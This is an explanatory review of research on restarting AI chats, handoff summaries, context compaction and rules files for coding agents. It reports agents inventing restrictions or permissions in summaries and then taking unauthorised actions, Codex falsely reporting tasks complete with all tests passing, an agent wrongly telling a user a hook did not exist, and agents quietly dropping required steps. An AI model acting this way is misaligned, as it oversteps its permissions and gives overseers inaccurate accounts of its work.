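Deciding whether to restart is harder with coding agents, because the agent may have done a lot of useful work by the time a run looks doubtful. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 30 failed runs and estimated the point in each at which restarting would have been better than continuing. The researchers then launched eight fresh runs for each failed run, with only the budget that remained at that point. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

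The result depended on restarting at the right points, which the researchers found by analysing the runs afterwards. A user can't do that while the agent is working. A fixed rule of restarting at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by seven percentage points, because it also interrupts runs that are going to succeed.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) found that early signs of trouble predicted which attempts at the same task would succeed barely better than chance. It also cites earlier work in which continuing beat starting over when both had the same token budget.

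Users can start a new conversation and still keep their files. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), the AI restarted without any of the old chat but could inspect the abandoned code changes and keep or discard them, which worked better than starting from nothing. Long repair attempts are often a bad sign. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), successful recoveries were much shorter than failed ones, perhaps partly because easy mistakes take less time to fix.

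### When a restart should help

Restarting is most likely to help when the user can put everything the task needs into the new message, or when the useful work is already saved in files. It should also help more when a late detail changes the whole answer, as in the snowball problem, than when each message adds a separate part, as in translation. If the next request refers to a draft or a test result that exists only in the old chat, the user needs to copy it into the new chat or continue in the old one.

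It also matters how likely the current answer is to be wrong. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, removing the old replies rescued 50.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 14.7% of right ones. If *f* is the chance that the current answer is wrong, the change pays on average when

0.509 × *f* > 0.147 × (1 − *f*),

which means when *f* is above about 22%. The exact threshold applies only to those tasks and models, and it assumes that the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone who can check the answer should keep it if it is right and restart only if it is wrong.

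Most of these experiments used simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also found that simulated users struggle to reproduce the misunderstandings that real users bring to a conversation. Because their own tests used simulated users, Laban and colleagues think the results probably understate how often models get lost.

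The tests don't necessarily also understate the benefit of restarting, because the joined-up messages contained every requirement, which a program had stored. A person who restarts after 40 messages has to remember or find their requirements, and may leave one out. The experiments on real chats don't measure this risk either, since they reused messages that people had already written.

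## Experiments on summaries, handoffs and split sessions

Users who start a new chat often ask the old one to write the summary. This saves effort, but the model's earlier mistakes are still in its context when it writes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* contains the most direct test of whether that matters.

### Who should write the handoff

The AC3 method normally uses a separate model to reconstruct the user's request from the user's messages alone. In one experiment, the researchers also let that model read the assistant's replies while doing this. They added its notes, containing the request and a review of the assistant's work, to the conversation and measured how often the assistant solved the task.

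| What the assistant received | Maths | Python | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| The conversation and notes, with the request drawn from the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The conversation and notes, with the request drawn from both sides | 40% | 11% | 8% |

On maths and Python tasks, notes written by a model that had read the assistant's replies led to worse results than no notes. The researchers call this pollution "contagious" because the model that should have caught the assistant's misreading adopted it. Each figure comes from a single trial on 19 to 25 difficult tasks, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

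Telling the model to ignore the replies did not solve the problem. In another version, it had to list each requirement with its source and treat the assistant's interpretations as hypotheses. It still did much worse than a model that never received the replies, scoring 40% against 80% on maths and 31% against 54% on databases. These groups were even smaller, with about 7 to 13 tasks each.

A faithful summary of the whole conversation didn't help either. On all 107 database tasks, a summary after every turn scored 53.3%, and 47.7% when the researchers repeated the test, compared with 56.1% for the full transcript and 75.7% for AC3's reset. The researchers had asked the summarising model to preserve content, not to look for errors. None of its 340 summaries pointed out a mistake by the assistant, so a summary could be accurate and still pass on a misunderstanding.

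This suggests that people should write their requirements themselves when they can. A quicker option is to paste only their own messages into a new chat and ask for an up-to-date list. They can then copy over any work they want to keep. Copying by hand matters because AC3's reset discards good material along with bad. In a test on 66 passages from the assistant's replies, the reset kept five and discarded all the ones that had been helping.

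If the old chat does write the handoff, the user should compare it with what they asked for, as Ines did when she deleted two lines about the abandoned extension. The experiments did not test handoffs written by people, who may also have accepted the assistant's mistake. They also used the cut-up tasks, so they don't cover work such as a half-finished report, where the handoff also needs some of what the assistant wrote.

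### Rules that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain new rules. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave two small models office and coding tasks with a record of which actions they were allowed to take. Partway through, the model wrote a summary, and a new session continued from it without the user's original request.

On new tasks, 1.2% of summaries from one model and 2.4% from the other contained a restriction that the record didn't support. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed these cases checked only summaries that a simpler program had flagged. In one case, a manager had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary described the approval as conditional. The next agent made the change in two of four runs.

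To test the effect of such sentences, Chu replaced them with neutral filler and reran the agent from the same point. Without the false permissions, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Removing false restrictions made less difference. Agents asked for confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 before, and a follow-up test found only a fragile effect. Stating the agent's real permissions stopped most of the requests. Someone who finds an invented rule in a handoff should therefore state the correct rule as well as delete the false one.

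Vague instructions seem to encourage these inventions. The agents' standing instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one that explained where approval requirements come from, the share of summaries containing unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks.

### A plan lost at compaction

An agent can also lose its reasons for a decision. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, found an example among sessions they had generated by having another AI play the user of the coding agent Pi. The simulated user complained that text copied from Pi with the mouse contained stray line breaks and spaces, and asked for an extension to fix this.

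The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to intercept Pi's own copy function so that ordinary copying would produce clean text. It chose this plan in its reasoning, the text a model writes before its visible reply, but compaction happened before it had written any of the extension. Afterwards, it built a workaround and told the user that the mouse copy "has no hook", meaning that an extension couldn't intercept it. This was false, and the agent found the hook again after the user objected.

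Woolford and Suzuki saved the conversation, the project files and the terminal state from just before the compaction. They started every new run from this snapshot and changed only the compaction method. A run counted as keeping the plan if its saved code intercepted Pi's own copy function. Three AI scorers judged the code without being shown which method each run had used.

| Method | What the agent received | What it could look up | Runs that kept the plan |
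|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | The whole history | Not needed | 15 of 15 |
| transparent-compact-pi | All user messages and the agent's visible text, word for word; a short line for each action; a notice of what was removed | The full history, including its reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| Pi's default | A summary written by the model | Nothing | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | A digest of early requests, files and commands, plus the latest stretch of work | Earlier entries, but not its reasoning | 12 of 35 |

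All three compaction methods left out the agent's reasoning, so none carried over the plan itself. But transparent-compact-pi, which Woolford designed, kept the visible text that followed from the plan, such as a sentence about checking how extensions connect to Pi's interface. Agents using this method kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs, against 25 of 70 for the other two methods combined. On a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, agents kept the plan in 14 of 20 runs with transparent-compact-pi and in none with Pi's default summary.

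In most runs where the agent abandoned the plan, it did so because it concluded that intercepting the copy function was impossible. The original agent had raised that doubt and resolved it. In six of the 15 uncompacted runs, the agent raised similar doubts, but it had the full history and resolved them every time. After compaction, an agent could read the same code and arrive at the same doubt without having the earlier answer.

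Pi's default summaries often seemed to make this worse. Of the 35 summaries, 26 said flatly that the approach couldn't work, and some agents then treated that verdict as something they had "confirmed earlier". But the summary's wording had no clear link to whether a Qwen run kept the plan. Mentioning the plan before re-reading the relevant code was a better predictor. Agents that did this kept the plan in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for agents that re-read the code without mentioning the plan first.

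The study covers a single decision, which the researchers picked because compaction had already gone wrong there, so it can't show how often such failures occur. Abandoning the plan also did not always produce bad software. But the case gives users a reason to ask for explanations as well as decisions in a handoff. A decision such as "intercept the copy function" is easy to overturn later if the handoff doesn't explain why the obvious objection is wrong.

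### Constraints and summaries of summaries

There is better evidence that summaries lose constraints. The compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of users' side rules, such as not deleting emails without permission. When a separate program collected the rules and added them after the summary, more than 90% survived. A user can do much the same by keeping their rules in a document and pasting them in unchanged.

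Summarizing repeatedly loses more information than summarizing once. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming test with three rules against cheating: they could not copy the original program, use the internet or wrap someone else's code. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

One remedy is never to summarise a summary. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) discards the previous summary each time and works only from original text. This cut costs by up to 50% on long coding tasks, while performance stayed level or improved. Someone on their fourth chat could do the same by going back to their original requirements instead of condensing the third chat's handoff again.

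There is less evidence about rejected options. Woolford and Suzuki cite users who complain that agents revive rejected approaches after compaction, or act on plans still awaiting approval. These are individual reports, and none of the experiments in this section measured how many rejected options a summary leaves out.

### One long session or many short ones

People who split their work across sessions are betting that the model doesn't need the whole history. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested this with agents under three regimes:

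1. **Full history.** Every action and result stays in one conversation.
2. **Compaction near a limit.** When the conversation reaches a set length, such as 36,000 tokens, the model summarises it. A new conversation starts with the original task and the summary.
3. **Compaction after every action.** The agent takes one action, updates its summary and starts again.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, and Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks.

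| Model and test | Full history | Near a limit (best setting) | After every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 74.8 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4 | 88.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

The middle column makes compaction look better than it usually was because it shows only the best result from several limits. Across all six benchmarks and every limit, scores with compaction ranged from 3.7 points below to 5.6 points above those with the full history for Opus 4.5, and from 3.3 below to 4.4 above for GPT-5.6 Sol. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction near a limit made the work 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper with Opus 4.5 and 2.4 to 5.0 times cheaper with GPT-5.6 Sol. These estimates assume that prices reflect the lower cost of running a model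 on short contexts, so users' actual savings may differ. With compaction after every action, the longest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

These agents had two advantages over someone who opens a new chat with a short summary. Every new conversation repeated the original task word for word, and the work stayed in files. The sessions also ran one after another, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone writes two chapters in parallel chats and changes their mind in one of them.

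Belcak and colleagues give a simple example of a task where compaction must eventually fail. An agent tosses a coin thousands of times and later needs the result of a particular toss, but a summary of limited length can't contain every result. Their solution is to store the full record and let the agent search it.

A searchable record doesn't always help. When Salle and colleagues saved the old conversation in a file, scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent also can't search for a decision if nothing prompts it to look for one. In the Pi case, only 8 of the agents' 37 searches with transparent-compact-pi were about the design or earlier decisions, and most of the rest were for exact outputs.

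### Notes carried across restarts

Notes have the same weakness, because an agent must decide to write them before the old text disappears. For *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions about whole books, some as long as 2.5 million tokens. The agents could hold only about 20,000 tokens at a time, but they could search the book and save notes. In the simplest setup, only the task, the instructions and the notes survived a restart.

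Models without special training rarely took useful notes, even though their instructions described the note-taking tool. GPT-5.5 wrote none on 337 test questions. GLM-5.3 produced no acceptable set of notes in 12,000 trial runs. The researchers accepted a set only if it had at least one note before each restart and no near-duplicates. Stappers had a milder version of this problem and had to keep reminding Claude to update its plan file.

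The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, partly on examples of good note-taking, and its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. Much of the gain came from general practice at the task, since training without the note-taking examples raised accuracy to 57.5%. Adding the examples raised it to 66.3%, and retrying doubtful answers added the remaining 1.5 points.

Strong models still did better with more of the book in their context. GLM-5.3 scored 74.3% with full books and 69.3% when it had to search and restart, while GPT-5.5 scored 56.7% and 13.1%. But running the whole test on full books with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,270, compared with $48 for the trained small model.

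### When a different model takes over

A transcript also contains examples of how the previous model worked, and a new model tends to copy them. In *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), one model started a series of linked tasks, such as buying compatible products within a budget, and another finished it. A small model that normally wrote short search queries wrote more detailed ones after it received a larger model's history. The larger model mentioned the budget less often and checked its work less often after it received the small model's history.

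Models also generally completed more of the remaining tasks when they took over from a stronger model than when they had handled every task themselves, and fewer when they took over from a weaker one. Stronger models leave fewer mistakes behind, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because a smaller one remained when the researchers compared histories with the same successes and failures.

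Summarising the history reduced the copying, which helped or hurt depending on which model took over. When the larger Qwen model took over from the smaller one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with a summary. When the smaller model took over from the larger one, it completed 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with a summary. The summary may have removed useful facts as well as good habits.

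Someone who moves from a weaker model to a stronger one may therefore be better off starting a new chat with a summary, while someone moving the other way should probably keep the full conversation. Choi and colleagues built a similar rule into a method called DASH. When a stronger model takes over, DASH summarises only the weaker model's work and leaves the stronger model's intact. It generally beat the alternatives on shopping and travel planning when the models changed repeatedly. Even with the summary, a stronger model that took over partway did worse than one that had handled every task itself.

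### From agent benchmarks to ordinary chats

The small losses that Belcak and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with the results of *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark contains 200 research, programming and office tasks that agents had solved in all three attempts before compaction. After compaction, models solved 56.7% of them on average, and the best model solved 68.5%.

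Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. One study used only tasks that the agent had solved three times in a row, so compaction couldn't improve its record. Belcak and colleagues also counted tasks that agents failed with the full history and solved after compaction. Chance will cause some failures on a fourth attempt, but an agent should rarely fail this often by chance on tasks it has just solved three times, so much of the loss is probably real. The two studies also used different tasks and different ways of continuing after the summary.

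Overall scores are a poor guide to what a particular summary has lost, because they average the losses and can't show which later question will fail (*What to Keep, What to Forget*, 2026). Salle and colleagues add that most agent benchmarks have a fixed goal and no user who adds instructions as the work proceeds. In a person's chat about a grant application, the goal isn't fixed, and there are often no files from which to recover lost details.

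*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) provides evidence closer to that situation. GPT-5.4-mini answered the last message of each of 180 real conversations three times, once with the full conversation, once with a summary of at most 160 words, and once with no earlier text. Another model rated how well each answer met the request, from 0 to 4. The average was 3.80 with the full conversation, 3.78 with the summary and 3.31 with the last message alone.

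Yet 30.8% of the answers based on a summary differed from the full-conversation answers in a way that could change what the user did, for example by recommending a different product. When the model was given no earlier text, the figure was 44.7%. Answers that differed were not usually worse, since the full conversation produced the higher-rated answer in 11.4% of cases and the lower-rated one in 8.5%. The model answered only once in each condition, so some of these differences would probably have appeared between two answers to the same full conversation.

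A short summary therefore seems good enough for many everyday questions, but it may lead to a different choice. Tannenbaum withheld the last message from the model writing the summaries so that it couldn't tailor them to that message. But a person writing a handoff usually knows what they will ask next and can include the information needed to answer it.

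## Rules files and reminders: what people write and whether it works

A rules file holds instructions that apply to every session in a project, whereas a handoff carries one task into a new session. Programmers use rules files to avoid retyping the same instructions. Many public software projects now contain them, so researchers can read what developers wrote and test whether agents do better with them.

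### What developers write down

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 rules files from 1,925 GitHub projects, written for Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot. Two people labelled a random sample of 332 files by the kinds of instruction they contained, and a third settled disagreements. An earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (Chatlatanagulchai, Thonglek and colleagues, 2025), labelled 253 Claude Code files from 242 projects in much the same way.

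| Kind of instruction | Earlier study (253 files) | Later study (332 files) |
|---|---|---|
| How to run tests | 60.5% | 75.9% |
| Coding details and style | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| How the software is organised | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| Working process, such as how to save changes | 37.2% | 65.1% |
| How to build and run the program | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Overview of the project | 48.2% | 59.0% |
| The agent's role and behaviour | 15.4% | 24.1% |
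| Security | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| Performance | 12.7% | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.3% | 8.7% |

The differences between the columns don't necessarily show a change over time, because the later study covered more tools and used revised labels. Typical rules are short and practical, such as "Run tests before committing" or "Prefer type hints and small, focused functions."

Rules about security and performance are rare in both samples. Developers may rely on code review or scanning software instead. They may also write rules mostly about faults they have noticed, and a slow test run is much easier to notice than a security hole.

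### How the files grow

Some rules look like reactions to an agent's behaviour. One project's file gives the running time of each set of tests and adds "NEVER CANCEL", presumably because an agent had stopped the tests early. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rules file that its author keeps as a record of failures.

Many coding agents have a command that writes the first version of the rules file, and these generated versions usually include a project overview. An overview may therefore come from the tool's template rather than from a developer's frustration.

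Changes made after the file is created are better evidence of what developers found missing. In *Agent READMEs*, 67.0% of the Claude Code files and about 60% of the others had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes to a project). The median gap between changes was about a day for Claude Code and Codex, and nearly three days for Copilot. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while the median deletion was under 15 words for every tool. Of the 100 later changes the researchers read, 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones, and at most 19 removed any.

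Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers add rules as they meet new requirements, rather than mainly rewording rules that failed. Their evidence is that revisions typically came more than two days after the previous change. But a developer can try several wordings before saving one, and the project's history would show only the last. The researchers also didn't trace what prompted each rule. If a project publishes its chat logs, a researcher could do this by checking whether a new rule had already appeared several times in the chat.

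Files that gain rules faster than they lose them can become outdated. One of the 100 changes corrected a setup command from `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. Until someone fixes such an error, every new session starts with the wrong command. The failure ledger's author also found a rules-related document that contained three different counts of the same collection.

### Whether agents complete more tasks

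Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex with two different models. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems from popular projects without rules files, and created 138 more from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written rules files. The agents attempted every task without a rules file and with a model-generated one, and they also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the finished code passed a set of tests.

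Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks, differences small enough to be chance. The generated files also raised costs by 20% and 23%. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 points, or about 13 extra successes in 552 attempts, which could also be chance. These files also raised costs. With Claude Code, for example, the average task cost $1.30 instead of $1.15.

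The agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files because they followed the rules files. But project overviews did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, went looking for the rules file and read it again, sometimes repeatedly, although the program had already given it the text.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks from three Python projects, and Codex attempted the same 15 plus two more. Each agent attempted its tasks three times under each of three conditions.

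| What the agent received | Claude Code: success | Codex: success |
|---|---|---|
| No rules file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole rules file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Reference pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

This experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. By Khatri's own calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, and detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

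Khatri also examined attempts that had failed only a few tests, to see whether the rules file could have helped them pass. In one, the agent had to renew a login before it expired, but instead wrote code that tried again after a failure. In another, it knew the relevant rule from the code but applied it incorrectly. More information about the project would probably not have fixed either mistake. When Khatri reran two of these tasks with and without the file, the file never turned a consistent failure into a success.

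### Where researchers found benefits

Some benefits of rules files are in efficiency rather than task success. Khatri cites a 2026 study by Lulla and colleagues in which agents with an AGENTS.md file finished faster and produced fewer output tokens.

Khatri found a similar effect in one project, a compiler called opshin. Its rules file warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the reference page. The average attempt took about 45 minutes without the file and 34 minutes with it. These figures come from only a handful of tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the main analysis. Still, the warning is a plausible explanation, because it gave the agent a reason to run only the tests it needed. Codex showed no such saving, and on a project with little to warn about,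 Claude Code was slightly slower with the file.

The type of task could explain part of the disagreement between studies. A rule can improve the results only if it changes what the agent does and the researchers measure that change. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions of the new tasks to be detailed and precise, which may have left less for a rules file to add. Both studies also used Python, which models know well. A rules file might help more in a project with an unusual language or build process.

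On the new tasks, agents did significantly better with files the developers had written than with generated ones. A generated file mostly summarises what the agent could find in the project by itself, while a developer can add unwritten conventions and warnings from experience.

The studies also measured different outcomes. A rules file can save output tokens by preventing a wasted test run, yet raise the total cost because the agent receives the file's text at every step. This doesn't fully explain the difference in results, since the agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* also took more steps when they had the files.

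Khatri offers another explanation, based on which tasks each agent finds difficult. A task can show a file's effect only if the agent sometimes passes it and sometimes fails. Of the 15 tasks both agents attempted, six met this condition for one agent but not the other. Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude models. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested both, so the choice of agent can't fully explain the disagreement.

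### Whether agents follow the rules

Task success is a poor measure of whether an agent follows the rules, because the agent can use the wrong tools or ignore the project's style and still write a program that passes every test. Rules files have a clearer effect on whether agents follow the rules than on task success. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, agents used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

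*Agent READMEs* includes two before-and-after comparisons of a rule to indent code by four spaces. In a project that used Claude Code, the share of the AI's new lines that broke the rule fell from 60.8% to 11.0% after developers added the rule to the file. In a project that used Copilot, it fell from 20.2% to 7.6%. Something else may also have changed, such as the model or the kind of work, but both drops are consistent with the results for uv.

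*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a more controlled test. In most of the 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the agent had a rules file with an instruction to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Like the marker rule, this instruction is harmless and easy to check. Without a rules file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment. McMillan then varied the file to see what affected whether the agent followed the instruction.

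| What changed | Functions that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these changes had a detectable effect. Anthropic warns that longer files reduce adherence, but McMillan found no sign of this up to 500 lines. The results for position and number of files are less certain, because the test could have missed differences of up to about six points. Models may also follow a very simple rule in a long file more reliably than a complicated one.

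The task mattered much more. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when it built a new analytics page, but in 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The two tasks differed in many ways, so this doesn't show that agents generally follow rules less often when they modify existing code.

Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% per function. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% compliance (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to about 69% after ten more functions (4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25 to 1). But one task showed no steady decline, and on another the decline was much steeper than average. McMillan noticed the overall decline during the analysis and had not predicted it, so another study needs to confirm it.

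In sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. The agent still added the comment to 55.0% of later functions. A missing marker therefore doesn't mean the agent has lost the rules for good, although some users of the trick assume it does.

The agent explicitly mentioned the rule in 9.7% of sessions. It followed the rule in 72.0% of functions in those sessions, compared with 62.8% in the others. An agent that mentions a rule may be a little more likely to follow it, but a user who relied on the mention would overlook the 28.0% of functions where the agent didn't.

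### When obedience lowers the score

A rule can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise complete. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents small programming projects with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral text of similar length. The agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests without a file and 90.9% with the rules file. Almost all the drop came from Codex, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents changed by less than 2.5 points.

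Two of the rules conflicted. One required a special key for any operation a user might retry, such as a payment, so that it couldn't take effect twice. The other required agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex required the key even for operations where the task hadn't specified one, and hidden tests failed because they didn't supply it. The other agents followed the task more closely. Codex passed every hidden test with the neutral text, so the extra length didn't cause the failures.

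The file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement, so Codex's interpretation was defensible. A benchmark that counts only passed tests would still score its obedience as incompetence. Codex gave no warning of a problem. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, when the code failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, but they checked its own interpretation. These 11 steps came from only four projects, and later steps inherited the first mistake, so the count doesn't show how often Codex would misjudge other rules.

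Dhuri found no real bugs of the kinds the checking software looked for, with or without the rules file. Several of the rules warned against mistakes the agents weren't making on these projects. Even an unnecessary rule can interfere with another instruction.

### Written rules and outside checks

A rules file depends on the model to apply it, but a separate program can check some rules. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns a rules file into such checks. For example, the rules file for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov puts a small program in front of npm that blocks this command and displays the rule when the agent tries to run it.

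Other checks analyse the code and can find a function written in a forbidden way, or a file that imports something from the wrong part of the project. For rules that need judgement, such as respecting the boundaries between components, a language model reviews the change and gives a warning but doesn't block it.

Sharma tested ContextCov with GPT-5.2 on the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks. The projects in those tasks had no rules files, so a language model wrote them from the projects' documentation and settings. In one condition, the agent had only the file. In another, a second model also reviewed its work and sent comments. In the third, the agent received messages from ContextCov's checks. Both conditions with feedback allowed up to five rounds of corrections.

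| Result | Rules file only | File and AI reviewer | File and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code broke none of the checked rules | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Code solved the task | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The top row gives the share of tasks in which the agent broke no checked rule. The improvement from 67.0% to 88.3% is large, but Sharma measured it with the same checks that had told the agent what to fix, so part of it was almost guaranteed. The checks are also sometimes wrong. People reviewed 384 violations that the tool had reported in existing code and judged about 83% correct. The tool is also designed to interpret unclear rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm", it blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for one folder.

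The extra rounds of correction alone don't explain the improvement, since the AI reviewer had just as many and the result was worse than with no reviewer. The reviewer often flagged things the checks didn't measure. It did improve the code by its own standards, approving 50.3% of the changes it had helped revise, compared with 29.2% of those made with the file alone.

Sharma also found only a loose connection between following the rules and solving the task, so a developer who cares about both needs to measure both. When the agent had only the rules file, its code solved 54.7% of the tasks in which it broke no checked rule and 49.5% of those in which it broke at least one.

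Outside checks are most useful for rules with a definite answer. In the invented grant application, a program could easily enforce Ines's 2,000-word limit but would struggle with her request for plain English. Checks could probably catch some of the rule violations that developers complained about in the coding logs. They would also help the developers who told interviewers they couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed, but only for rules a program can test.

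### Reminders at the moment of need

Another approach is to repeat a rule shortly before the agent needs it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) explains that the coding agent OpenDev does this because instructions consistently lost influence in sessions with more than 15 tool calls, which are actions such as opening a file or running a command. One agent told to run the tests after every edit did so at first but had quietly stopped after 20 tool calls. Others declared a job finished when half of the to-do list was incomplete.

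Bui attributes this to the model paying more attention to recent text than to instructions at the start of a long session. That is plausible, but the work also changes during a session. McMillan found that obedience varied with the kind of file the agent was writing, so a rule can seem to lose its effect when the agent has only moved on to different work. In two of McMillan's tasks, however, obedience also fell within a single kind of file, which a change in the work can't easily explain.

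OpenDev detects eight situations in which agents often go wrong. If an agent tries to stop with unfinished items on its to-do list, the program sends it a short message listing them. If an edit fails because the file has changed, the message is an instruction to reread the file and retry. Reminders about unfinished items appear at most twice, and those about errors at most three times. Before Bui set these limits, some reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to the reminders.

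The form of the reminder also seemed to matter. OpenDev inserts it as a user message because the model was less likely to act on it when it came as another standing instruction. Specific advice for six kinds of error worked better than a general message to try again. Bui observed this while developing one program and gives no figures for the improvement.

A pilot study, *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), likewise found that messages sent during a session could improve how agents used their tools, but only under some conditions. In one case, the agent installed a missing program for running tests when it got no reminder. When it was reminded to reconsider the cause of the error, it first tried to write a substitute and installed the program only after several more failures. The study recommends waiting before sending a reminder, to see whether the error recurs and whether the agent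 is already dealing with it.

*OPRD* (2026) builds reminders for coding agents in a similarly selective way. It adds a reminder right after a result that reveals a problem, such as a failed test or an edit outside the task, and adds nothing if no suitable reminder exists.

Timing matters for notes as well as rules, because an agent may never open its notes. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) reports a test in which an agent had a memory full of facts relevant to its task, tools to search it and instructions to use them. The agent didn't consult the memory once in 114 turns. The paper proposes that the program supply a stored note automatically when the agent reaches a particular file or event.

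There is little direct evidence here on how much repeating a standing rule helps when the rule is still in the model's context. McMillan recommends reminders but did not test them. Dhuri planned a condition that repeated the rules at every step but never ran it. In the email deletion and program change experiments described earlier, restating requirements helped but did not make the models reliable, so a user who repeats an important rule still needs to check the result.

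## User trials of interfaces built to replace the workarounds

Three research teams have built interfaces meant to reduce the effort of copying chats, repeating rules and asking agents what they remember. Each team first asked people about their habits. CanvasConvo replaces copied chats and extra browser tabs with branches on a map. Mutable Transcripts lets users rewrite a conversation instead of adding corrections. MemoSync lets developers see and approve what a coding agent remembers. Participants liked all three interfaces, but only the MemoSync trial measured whether their work improved.

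### Branches on a map

CanvasConvo shows the same conversation as an ordinary chat and as a canvas, where each message is a box with lines connecting it to the messages before and after. From any message, users can start a branch, which copies the conversation up to that point and then continues separately. They can zoom out to see the whole conversation, zoom in to read one message, or use a timeline to return to earlier points. They can also select a passage and have the model shorten or rephrase only that part.

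Amin and colleagues gave the program to 24 people for five days, without a comparison group. Everyone first did an assigned task, such as developing several versions of a study plan, and the instructions encouraged them to create branches and look at the canvas. They then used the program for their own work.

The logs contain 165 conversations and 1,225 messages. Participants created 79 branches, about three each, and opened branches 93 times. Those 93 openings may include first looks at new branches, so they don't show that people often returned to old ones. The totals combine the set task with free use. If everyone created two branches for the set task, those would make up 48 of the 79.

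Chat made up 47.2% of logged actions and the canvas 28.3%. Participants tended to prefer chat for quick questions and the canvas for navigating longer work. One participant used separate branches for an event's materials and its guest list, and later used the canvas to return to an idea they had abandoned. Another reused a prompt in several branches to compare plans for someone with an hour a day and someone with 20 minutes a day.

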